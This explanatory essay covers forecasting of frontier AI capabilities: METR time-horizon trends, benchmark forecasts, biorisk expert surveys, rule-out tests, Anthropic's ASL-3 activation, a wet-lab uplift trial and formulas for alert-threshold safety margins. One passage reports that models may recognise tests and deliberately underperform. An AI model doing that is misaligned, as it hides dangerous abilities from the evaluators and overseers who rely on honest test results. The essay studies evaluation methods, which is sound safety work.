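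In June, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and reported that they could not set an upper bound on the model's abilities (METR, 2026). It had to rely on other evidence, including information from Anthropic, to judge that the model was a roughly on-trend advance. A test with no tasks left that are difficult for the model gives only a lower bound on its abilities, so it stops working as a forecast just as models approach the levels people are most worried about.

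In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's updated results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker where the work required judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

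Researchers disagree about how much of the trend carries over to real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google on tasks that models completed 80% of the time. The extrapolated figures were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam had to derive the extrapolated figures from a general capability index, which critics consider a questionable measure. Still, it is hard to explain so large a gap by the index alone, and METR itself has found that models do worse on messier tasks. The trend may transfer better to hacking, where an exploit either works or doesn't, than to planning, where flaws show up months later.

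Uncertainty about how long tasks take humans affects the estimated level of the time horizon more than its growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with that uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a doubling time of 129 days, a shift that large could make a forecast of when models will cross a given level wrong by about five months, even if the growth rate is well known.

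### Forecasting scores on particular tests

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) forecast scores on individual benchmarks. They used a straight line to predict a model's Chatbot Arena rating from its release date. Chatbot Arena is a site where people choose the better of two models' answers. They then converted the rating into a benchmark score with an S-shaped curve, which keeps the forecast below the maximum score.

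They tested six versions of this idea on 38 existing models, fitting each version to older models and using it to predict newer ones. The version they chose had a typical error of about 10 percentage points. Some of the test periods were only two months long, though, so this is weak evidence of how accurate forecasts a year ahead would be.

In February 2025 they published forecasts for SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs), Cybench (hacking exercises) and RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks, where a score of 1.0 matches human experts). The simple setup gave every model the same basic tools. The best setup also drew on the highest scores anyone had published.

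| Benchmark | January 2026, simple setup | January 2026, best setup | Expected date of a high score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.0 in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was roughly on course halfway through its period. In the discussion under *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a commenter put the best score at about 75% in August 2025, up from about 64% in the spring. Meeting the forecast would take another 12 points by January, about the same pace. The commenter noted that *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast progress, had required a score of 85% by the end of that August.

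The only evidence on the RE-Bench forecast is indirect. METR draws some of its time-horizon tasks from RE-Bench, and Cotra reports that by February 2026 Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. This gives no reason to think the forecast of expert-level results by December was too optimistic. Either way, the forecast's interval of nearly eight years was too wide to plan around.

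The comparison between setups is probably more useful than any single date. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple setup and 62% with the best public one. The forecast date for a 90% score was January 2028 with the simple setup and March 2026 with the better one. A developer that puts little effort into elicitation (drawing out a model's best performance) could therefore expect a danger to arrive almost two years later than it does, even if its trend line were perfect.

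Pimpale and colleagues also warned that their forecasts might underestimate the pace of progress, because nearly all their data predated models trained to reason at length before answering. Trend forecasts in general have this weakness, because they assume that whatever drove past progress will keep driving it at the same rate.

### Do abilities arrive in jumps?

A trend gives no warning of an ability that goes from absent to strong in a single model generation. In 2022, researchers working on BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, noticed sudden jumps in the scores on certain tasks. Wei and colleagues called such abilities emergent in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). Schaeffer and colleagues responded in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). According to Pimpale and colleagues, they argued that whether a jump appears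 depends heavily on the metric, and that a jump on one metric can be smooth progress on another.

Suppose a task has ten steps and a model must get every step right. If it gets each step right 70% of the time, it completes the task 3% of the time. At 80% per step it completes the task 11% of the time, at 90% it does so 35% of the time, and at 95% it does so 60% of the time. Someone who measures only finished tasks therefore sees almost no success and then a steep rise, even though the model is improving steadily on single steps.

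The jump is still real for some purposes. A ten-step attack that fails at step nine may do no harm, so the all-or-nothing score can be the one that tracks the danger. But the reply does show that measuring the steps might have revealed a smoother signal earlier, which is useful for early warning if the testers know which steps matter.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, extends the point about metrics to the time horizon. Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were almost no harder for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A modest improvement in a model can therefore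 appear as a large jump in its time horizon within this range.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes further and argues that no existing measure of AI ability has equal units, the way the Celsius scale does. If so, nobody can say whether a new model was a large or small improvement. I think this is right about general ability but matters less for early warning, where people mostly need to know whether a model can do a particular dangerous thing yet.

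AI progress has been faster since 2025, but there is no clear case of an ability appearing without earlier signs. In the LessWrong post *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled having thought that an eight-hour horizon by August 2025 was a real possibility, because companies were training much larger models and using far more reinforcement learning. Progress did speed up, but there were no very large jumps. In 2026 METR judged Mythos 5 to be roughly on trend. METR later found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was "a substantial step" above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers (METR, 2026).

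With so few models, a jump and a faster trend can be hard to tell apart. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's models and found that a jump at the first Mythos model, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also matched the points quite well. This is one forum user's reading of a chart, but the distinction affects forecasts because progress returns to its old pace after a single jump, while a steeper slope brings every later forecast date closer.

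Scores can also jump for reasons unrelated to the metric, such as better tools. On a test of finding and exploiting a common type of software flaw, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the flaws. Other researchers then gave it better tools and a better procedure, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. No trend across models would have predicted this rise, because the model had not changed.

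### The argument that evaluations cannot forecast

That example comes from *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), by Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They accept that evaluations can prove that a model has an ability, but deny that evaluations can reliably forecast the abilities of future models.

Their argument targets the use of precursor capabilities as warning signs. A developer that finds no precursor assumes it can safely keep scaling until the next test. For this to work, precursors must exist and be measurable, and testers must find them before the dangerous ability arrives. Barnett and Thiergart describe three ways it could turn out:

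- The precursor appears well before the dangerous ability, and the developer has time to prepare.
- The precursor appears first, but the gap is shorter than the interval between tests, so the dangerous ability arrives before anyone looks again.
- Both appear together, perhaps because the same underlying improvement produced them, and there is no warning period at all.

A developer can deal with the short gap by testing more often, but this does not help if both abilities appear at the same time. Breakthroughs in training or elicitation could cause this, and Barnett and Thiergart see no way to rule out such breakthroughs by testing current models.

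This is a convincing argument that past scores don't guarantee the next model will follow the trend. But a forecast can be useful without being a guarantee, and the evidence since 2024 suggests that trends predict the direction of progress well and its timing less well. Cotra's forecast was wrong by a wide margin within two months, yet anyone who had acted on it would have been right to prepare for much more capable software agents.

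How much the objection matters also depends on the risk. Barnett and Thiergart grant that if a dangerous ability arrives suddenly, thorough testing of the finished model could still reveal it before release, in time to prevent misuse by customers. That does not help if the model itself poses the danger during training or use inside the company. In that case, developers need a forecast before the model exists, when forecasts are weakest.

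### From a test result to a risk estimate

Even with a perfect forecast of test scores, a government would need an estimate of how likely harm is if a model reaches a given score to know how much to worry. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked experts for such estimates in biology.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports the answers of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. Of the experts, 78% had a doctorate and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute invited generalists who had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

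The participants estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put the baseline at 0.3%. The participants then considered thirteen scenarios in which AI had gained some ability, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The median expert's estimate rose to 1.5% given some of these abilities, including matching the virologists.

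The fivefold increase is easier to use in absolute terms. The risk goes from about one such epidemic in 330 years to one in 67. If each epidemic killed exactly 100,000 people, the increase would add 1,200 expected deaths a year.

To get from these answers to a current risk, one also needs the probability q that AI already has the ability:

annual risk = q × 1.5% + (1 − q) × 0.3%

The estimated risk is 0.42% for someone who thinks q is 10%, but 1.5%, more than three times as high, for someone who knows that AI has the ability. Most participants did not expect AI to beat human experts on the virology test until after 2030, but when researchers ran the test, models had already done so. The experts' own conditional estimates therefore implied a present risk well above their baseline.

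The 1.5% forecast is much less reliable than the test result. Nobody can check a forecast of such a rare event against a track record, and a conditional estimate doesn't necessarily measure what the AI capability itself would cause. An expert told that AI matches top virologists may raise the estimate partly because other powerful AI tools would probably exist by then too.

A later survey also suggests that experts can overrate what a high score means in practice. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict the results of a randomized trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks with and without AI. The median forecast was that 12% of novices without AI would succeed at three core tasks, but only 7% did. The forecasters also expected AI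 to help more than it did.

So forecasters expected the test result later than it came and expected too much from AI in the laboratory. These errors push the risk estimate in opposite directions, and there is no reason to think they cancel out. When a model passes the virology test years earlier than forecast, it makes sense to show the experts the laboratory results and ask them for a new estimate before treating 1.5% as the current risk.

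## What clean and ambiguous results show

Forecasts start from test results, and many of these are hard to interpret. If testers look for a dangerous ability and find nothing, the model may still have it, because they may not have looked hard enough. Sometimes a model does well enough to worry testers but not well enough to prove that it is dangerous. Such a result doesn't establish that the risk is high, because it often comes from a test that could only have shown the model to be safe.

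### When testers find nothing

How much you learn from a clean result depends on how likely the test was to catch a dangerous model. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and the test never flags a harmless model. If the test catches 90% of dangerous models, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1%. If it catches 30% of them, the chance falls only to about 7%.

Tests can miss abilities when testers do too little to draw out a model's best performance (under-elicitation), as happened in the first tests of GPT-4 Turbo's hacking ability. Refusals can also hide an ability, so developers test "helpful-only" versions, which haven't been trained to refuse. But these versions are not always the most capable. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, it reported in their system card, a document of test results, that the finished models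 did better than the helpful-only versions on a long virology task.

Testers also have limited time. One researcher, writing for METR (2026), notes that companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release. Budgets can be small too. In a test of designing RNA sequences, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5.1 two hours of tool use and a million tokens, the units of text that models read and write. A million tokens cost about $50 at the price of the company's Fable 5.1 model, while two or three hours of a specialist's time would cost several hundred dollars. The model might have done better with a larger budget, and an attacker could choose to pay for one.

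Developers do little of their own testing for some risks. For example, Anthropic ran no chemical-weapons tests of its own on the Claude 4 models because it gave priority to biology, and relied instead on analysis by British and American government institutes.

A model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave differently than in ordinary use, or even underperform on purpose. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 warns that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. This is harder to fix than ordinary under-elicitation, which usually shrinks as testers put in more work, because a model that is holding back may continue to do so however many times they try.

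Even when the tests are sound, a developer can draw too strong a conclusion from them. In February 2026 Anthropic judged the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development to be very low. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the company's risk report, with access to some unpublished material, and concluded that the report did not adequately support the judgment. METR objected to the rigor of the argument, which is not evidence that the risk was high, but outsiders had less reason for confidence than "very low" suggested.

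### The rule of three

If testers make n independent attempts and none succeeds, they can calculate how high the true success rate might still be. Setting the chance of n failures in a row, (1 − p)^n, to 5% and solving for the success rate p gives a 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This is called the rule of three because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the true rate were above the bound, the testers would have seen at least one success more than 95% of the time.

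After 100 attempts with no successes, the true success rate could still be about 3%, and after 1,000 it could still be about 0.3%. At a rate of 0.3%, a million similar attempts would produce about 3,000 successes.

The bound covers only the kind of attempts that the testers made. Suppose they try 1,000 different prompts once each and all of them fail. The average success rate for prompts from that source is then probably below 0.3%. But one prompt in 500 could still work every time, since a random sample of 1,000 would miss all such prompts about 14% of the time. An attacker who finds one can reuse it with a 100% success rate.

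The attempts also have to be independent. If testers run ten tasks a hundred times each, they have made 1,000 attempts, but a model that cannot do a task may fail it all hundred times. In the extreme case, where every repeat on a task gives the same result, they really have only ten observations. The upper bound on the share of such tasks that the model can do is then 26%, instead of 0.3%. (For samples this small, the exact formula is better than 3/n.)

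The bound no longer applies once someone gives the model new tools, fine-tunes it or finds a new jailbreak, because p may have changed. If the model recognized the test, p was different in testing than in use. More attempts then make the estimate of the success rate in testing more precise, but they don't bring it closer to the success rate in use.

### Why passing a rule-out test settles little

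Anthropic divides its tests into rule-out and rule-in tests. Any model with the dangerous ability should pass a rule-out test, so a model that fails one despite good elicitation probably lacks the ability. A rule-in test is hard enough that passing it would show that the model has the ability. Rule-in tests usually require trials with human participants, which are difficult to run, so most of Anthropic's tests are rule-out tests.

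When a model passes a rule-out test, developers can no longer use that test as evidence that the model is safe. The pass is only weak evidence of danger, because harmless models can pass too. For example, Anthropic set its threshold on the Virology Capabilities Test at the experts' average score. Claude Opus 4 beat that score, but so had Claude Sonnet 3.7, which the company had already judged safe enough for its ordinary safeguards.

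Rule-out tests also stop being useful quickly. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examined eight developers and found that models had rapidly reached top scores on the publicly described biology benchmarks, including those that specialists had designed to measure practical lab skills. Even those benchmarks leave out much of the difficulty of real laboratory work, so it was unclear what the high scores implied about risk.

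A developer can set two thresholds for the same test. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling the danger out and a score above 80% as ruling it in, while scores in between called for further testing. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and about 64%, both between the thresholds, but Anthropic still ruled out the danger for Sonnet 4. It did not rule it out for Opus 4.

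This was defensible because other evidence also separated the two models. For example, biosecurity specialists from the consultancy Deloitte found Sonnet 4 similar to its predecessor and clearly weaker than Opus 4. But people had to weigh the results against each other rather than rely on the preset thresholds alone.

### The activation of ASL-3 in May 2025

AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is Anthropic's name for a set of safeguards stricter than those it used for earlier models. Its policy required these safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical background to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

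Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company came to apply these protections. Sonnet 3.7, released earlier that year, was well below the threshold for requiring them, but it had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons. Anthropic expected that a model would soon be near or past the threshold. It decided to put the new safeguards on its next top model whether or not the tests showed they were necessary, because it wanted them ready early and expected the first version to need a lot of fixing.

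The next top model was Opus 4. In the most realistic biology test, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others also had a Claude model without safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans.

| Group | Average score | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70× |
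| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53× |

Anthropic had decided that an uplift of up to 2.8× would keep the risk acceptable and that 5× or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift of 2.53× was within the acceptable range, but the company considered it too close to the limit to rule out the need for ASL-3.

The small groups justify that caution. If both averages were off by their full stated margins, the true ratio could be as low as about 1.3× or as high as about 6.3×, a range that includes both of Anthropic's thresholds. Every participant made at least one critical mistake, but with only ten participants, up to 26% of similar people might avoid such mistakes (the 95% confidence limit from the exact form of the rule of three).

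The trial also had little chance of proving danger, so in practice it could only rule danger out, although human trials usually serve as rule-in tests. Since the control group averaged 25%, even a perfect score with the model would have given an uplift of only 4×, below the 5× threshold. Anthropic's alternative threshold was a raw uplift of 0.8. If that means the difference between the two averages, the trial could not have reached it either, because the largest possible difference was 0.75.

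Other evidence was more worrying. Deloitte's specialists thought Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of acquiring a weapon, though it made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Some outside testers told Anthropic that the model performed "qualitatively differently" from any they had tested. But it beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than Sonnet 3.7 and far short of the threshold of 27.

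Anthropic strengthened its safeguards for Opus 4 without claiming to have found that the model was dangerous. The company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that "it's close enough that we can't rule it out". Anthropic added classifiers, separate models that check requests and answers and block harmful ones, and paid outsiders to find ways around them. It also introduced more than 100 security controls to make the model harder to steal. These measures had drawbacks, including extra computing and the blocking of some legitimate questions. Anthropic said it might remove them if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

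It never did so. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company has since required ASL-3 for every model whose general capabilities match or exceed those of Opus 4. It reserves the expensive uplift trials for weaker models that might not need such strict safeguards. As a result, the report's uplift figures for its strongest model, Opus 4.6, are those of Opus 4. This is a sensible way to spend a testing budget, but it left the question about Opus 4 open and produced no new uplift figures for the stronger models.

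### The zone of ambiguity

In February 2026, nine months after the activation, Anthropic (2026) described its position as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to argue that the risk was high. The company had expected capability thresholds to be clearer. It had also hoped that reaching one would help convince governments and other developers to act, but its own uncertainty made the case weak.

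The *Risk Report* gives three reasons why the uncertainty persisted:

- Anthropic does not know how skilled an attacker would be.
- Experts disagree about how much hands-on experience matters.
- Testers have to use harmless substitutes for the dangerous tasks.

Better models do not solve any of these problems, so results could stay ambiguous for several model generations. With the ASL-3 safeguards in place, Anthropic rated the remaining risk as "very low but not negligible".

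The same difficulty later appeared at a higher level of danger. In 2025, Anthropic was confident that its models were far from being able to help experts create new kinds of biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic still judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed that threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". According to the Orlando radio station WDBO, the company said in September 2026 that "the evidence is no longer certain" about its current models and dangerous biological research.

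### The wet-lab trial of 2026

One way to resolve an ambiguous result is to measure what people can do in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues ran the largest published trial of this kind between June and August 2025. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks of experience in the relevant lab techniques. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off.

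Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Their five tasks together imitated building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used harmless materials. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

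The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. With AI, 4 of 77 succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

Like most clean results, this one does not rule out a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it.

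The partial results were more favorable to AI. About 69% of the AI group grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group did so about six days sooner. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group got that far. In an analysis they had not planned, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

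The trial is fairly good evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but weak evidence against a moderate one. Computer-based tests have shown much larger effects. On one about human pathogens, the novices studied by Zhang and colleagues scored 41% with models and 10% without.

Poor elicitation may explain part of the gap. In the AI group, 40% of participants never uploaded an image, although photographs might have helped them see what was going wrong. However, people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, and the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

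The trial still led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat, according to the METR researcher who co-authored it. After Parry and colleagues showed forecasters the results and each other's predictions, the forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved much closer together. The forecasters also said they would expect human-caused outbreaks to be twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift.

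By the time such a trial ends, stronger models are available. Four new frontier models came out during this trial, and participants could use Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last few days. Opus 4.6 was already out when the paper appeared in February 2026. The METR researcher therefore suggests running a trial about every six months to check how to interpret the results of faster tests. This would work only if developers can tighten safeguards after a release, which they cannot do once people have downloaded a model.

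Anthropic says it supported "an extensive wet-lab trial" whose results were ambiguous, but it is not clear whether it meant the study by Hong and colleagues. Anthropic staff helped with that study, and one of its funders was the Frontier Model Forum, to which Anthropic belongs. However, six days after the paper came out, an Anthropic employee said the results of the company's trial were still to come.

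### Karnofsky's argument against a single line

That employee was Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea of if-then policies in 2023 and later led the rewriting of Anthropic's own. In February 2026 Karnofsky argued, speaking personally, that the original idea had relied on a line that does not exist. The argument has five steps:

1. An if-then policy was supposed to do two jobs at one threshold: stop a developer from creating serious risk, and give the world evidence that would justify wider action.
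2. To do the first job, the threshold has to come early, at about the point where the developer can no longer show that the risk is low.
3. To do the second, it has to come late, when the evidence of high risk is strong enough to convince people who are not already worried.
4. These points are far apart. Anthropic reached the first in May 2025, and nine months of further work, including a randomized trial, had not brought it to the second.
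5. In between, governments and competitors will not treat AI as dangerous until someone proves it safe. If one company pauses, it will look alarmist and its rivals will carry on.

Karnofsky concluded that a company should not promise in advance to pause on its own at the early point. Such a promise also gives its staff a strong reason to decide that a model is below the threshold. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments, but reported feeling that pressure.

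The fourth step is well supported for biology, but biology is probably an unusually hard case. Nobody can ethically test whether a model helps people make a real weapon, and the substitute tests take months. For hacking, testers can check directly whether an attack works on a copy of the target system, so the gap between the two points may be much shorter. The fifth step depends on politics and on who the competitors are, either of which could change. Karnofsky accepted that it might be right for one company to pause in some future situation.

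### Whether a failed rule-out is enough

The best reply to Karnofsky is that a developer does not need to convince anyone else before it protects people from its own model. On this view, the developer has to show that the risk is low, and if it cannot, it has enough reason to take precautions. Anthropic's policy in 2025 already worked this way. Anthropic explained that it had to apply the stricter safeguards if a model reached the threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it.

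Two practical reasons support putting the burden of proof there. If decisive evidence of danger is impossible to get safely, a developer that waits for it may never act. Safeguards also take time to build. The METR researcher estimates that recent classifiers took teams of engineers months to build, and argues that developers should have safeguards ready before a trial shows they are needed.

Karnofsky could accept most of this, and counted Anthropic's defenses against jailbreaks as a partial success. The main disagreement is about precautions that are expensive and depend on what others do. A classifier makes a company's own model harder to misuse whatever its competitors do, and the company can loosen it if it proves unnecessary. A pause costs far more, and it may prevent little harm if a rival soon releases a similar model. Failing to rule out a danger therefore seems enough to justify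 a measure like a classifier, but a pause needs further argument about how severe the danger is and how others would respond.

"We cannot rule it out" can be true even when the danger is unlikely. If there is a 2% chance that a model could help a novice cause an epidemic, strict safeguards may well be justified. A company would overstate its evidence if it reported such a result as a discovery of danger, but it would also be wrong to drop the safeguards because nobody has proved the danger.

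## Where to set the alert threshold

An alert threshold is useful only if it leaves enough time to build safeguards before a model becomes dangerous. To choose one, the developer has to decide what to measure and then work out how far below the danger level to set the alert.

### What to measure

*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) compares thresholds based on training compute, risk, capability and outcomes.

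Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is easy to measure, and developers can plan it before there is a model to test. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. But as algorithms improve, developers can build a dangerous model with less compute, so a fixed compute threshold misses small dangerous models and flags many large harmless ones for testing. The Forum considers compute useful at best as a first filter.

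A risk threshold limits the estimated harm itself. The Forum, citing a 2024 paper by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, explains that such thresholds usually combine a probability with a size of harm, such as a number of deaths. Aviation regulators, for example, cap the chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. They have records of past failures and understand how aircraft fail, whereas AI developers have little such data and may face kinds of failure that nobody has seen. Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and the Forum thinks that discussion should extend well beyond the companies.

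A risk threshold can require a government to act on an AI ability that nobody has confirmed. The experts estimated the risk of an epidemic at 0.3% a year at baseline and 1.5% if AI could match top virologists. If a government decided to tolerate no more than 0.6%, it would have to act once the chance that AI had this ability reached 25% (0.3% + 0.25 × 1.2% = 0.6%). If the risk with such an AI were 3% instead of 1.5%, a chance of only 11% would be enough. These figures are only an illustration, because the estimates are too uncertain to support a precise limit.

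Most safety frameworks use capability thresholds. Testers can measure a capability more easily than a risk, and capability is a better indicator of danger than compute. But a capability threshold doesn't account for who will get the model or what they will connect it to.

To set an outcome-based threshold, a developer starts from a disaster it wants to prevent and describes scenarios that could lead to it. Meta's 2025 framework takes this approach, basing its threshold on whether a model would uniquely enable such a scenario. The scenarios can stay the same while models and tests change. However, as the Frontier Model Forum points out in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a complete and realistic set is hard to write. The word "uniquely" may also exclude a model that only matches an existing dangerous one.

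A developer can combine these measures. It can use compute to decide which models to test closely, act when a model reaches a chosen level of capability, and justify that level by the outcomes and risks it wants to avoid.

### Why one level is not enough

A developer with only a capability threshold finds out that it needs stronger safeguards at the moment it needs them. It must then either stop work while it builds them or continue without enough protection. An alert threshold that comes early enough lets the developer avoid that choice.

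Some frameworks have two thresholds for reasons other than early warning. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) describes one for dangerous capabilities and another for whether a model with safeguards is safe enough to release. A developer reaches the second only after a model has crossed the first, so neither gives early notice, and an alert threshold has to come before both.

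### Calculating the safety margin

The safety margin, the distance between the alert threshold and the capability threshold, has to cover all the progress that can happen before the safeguards are ready. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the alert threshold at one test, and nobody notices that models have passed it until the next. The developer then needs time to build the safeguards. The tests may also have understated the model's ability all along. This gives:

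safety margin = growth rate × (time between tests + time to build safeguards) + allowance for under-elicitation

Suppose ability doubles every 4 months, tests run every 3 months and safeguards take 5 months to build. The developer needs 8 months' notice, and ability doubles twice in that time, so the alert threshold should be a quarter of the capability threshold. If testing may understate ability by half, allowing for one more doubling lowers the alert threshold to an eighth.

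In symbols, let C be the capability threshold, d the doubling time, T the time between tests, S the time to build safeguards, and k the factor by which testing may understate ability. The alert threshold A is:

A = C ÷ (k × 2^((T + S)/d))

The calculation needs a scale on which doubling is meaningful, such as METR's time horizon, since one task can take a person twice as long as another. A percentage score on a benchmark usually isn't such a scale, because a model that scores 20% doesn't necessarily have a quarter of the ability of one that scores 80%. If the score rises by a steady 5 points a month, the developer can subtract 40 points from the capability threshold to cover the 8 months, then subtract a further allowance for under-elicitation. If the rise isn't steady, the developer can forecast when models will reach the capability threshold and set the alert at the score expected 8 months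 earlier.

The allowance for under-elicitation is the hardest term to estimate. One way to estimate it is to compare an older model's first results with the best results anyone later got from it. This underestimates the allowance if nobody has yet found the best way to use the older model.

### When growth speeds up

With the same 3 months between tests and 5 months of building, the alert threshold falls quickly as the doubling time gets shorter:

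| Doubling time | Safety margin | Alert threshold, as a share of the capability threshold | The same, if tests may understate ability by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.1 doublings | 45% | 23% |
| 4 months | 2 doublings | 25% | 12.5% |
| 3 months | 2.7 doublings | 16% | 8% |
| 2 months | 4 doublings | 6% | 3% |

The first two rows match METR's original and current estimates for time horizons. A dangerous ability may grow at a different rate, but the example shows how relying on an outdated trend can leave too little time to prepare safeguards. Suppose a developer set its alert threshold at 45% of the capability threshold because it expected ability to double every 7 months, but it doubles every 4. Models then go from the alert threshold to the capability threshold in about 4.6 months. The next test may come 3 months into that period, leaving about 1.6 months to prepare safeguards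 that take 5 months. By the time the safeguards are ready, models are at about 1.8 times the capability threshold.

Testing more often would not be enough, because even with daily tests the developer would have only 4.6 months to build safeguards that take 5. The developer would still have to lower the alert threshold or start building before the alert. If it already has the safeguards, the margin only needs to cover the 3 months between tests, and the alert threshold can be at 59% of the capability threshold, even with a doubling every 4 months.

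It therefore makes sense to base the margin on the fastest growth that seems plausible over the next 8 months, instead of the average over past years. A wider margin causes more false alarms, so the right choice also depends on how much disruption they cause.

The formula also assumes that ability rises smoothly. If a new model is four times as capable as the last, a single release uses up a margin of two doublings. A developer that expects such steps has to test during training, while it can still stop short of the capability threshold.

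### Anthropic's early buffer

Anthropic promised in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, to test a model each time its effective compute had increased fourfold, including during training. Effective compute counts improvements in training methods as extra computing power. Anthropic also promised to test every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools.

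The company aimed for a "safety buffer" of 6×. A model that just missed the warning level at one test could advance by a factor of four before the next test and still be a factor of 1.5 below the level of concern. That remaining margin let training continue while the tests ran.

The buffer left no time for building safeguards, so the policy required the company to pause training if a model set off the warning before the safeguards were ready. A promised pause can replace the time missing from the buffer, because the company's own models stop improving while it catches up. If the company drops the promise, it needs either a wider buffer or safeguards built in advance.

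But the policy measured the buffer in compute, and nobody knew how much dangerous ability a sixfold increase would bring. Anthropic expected it might later need to test after every doubling of effective compute or use a larger buffer.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the calendar interval to six months. In the example with a 4-month doubling time, such a change would lower the alert threshold from 25% to about 15% of the capability threshold. The effect on Anthropic's actual margin was probably smaller, because a much stronger new model would have triggered testing anyway.

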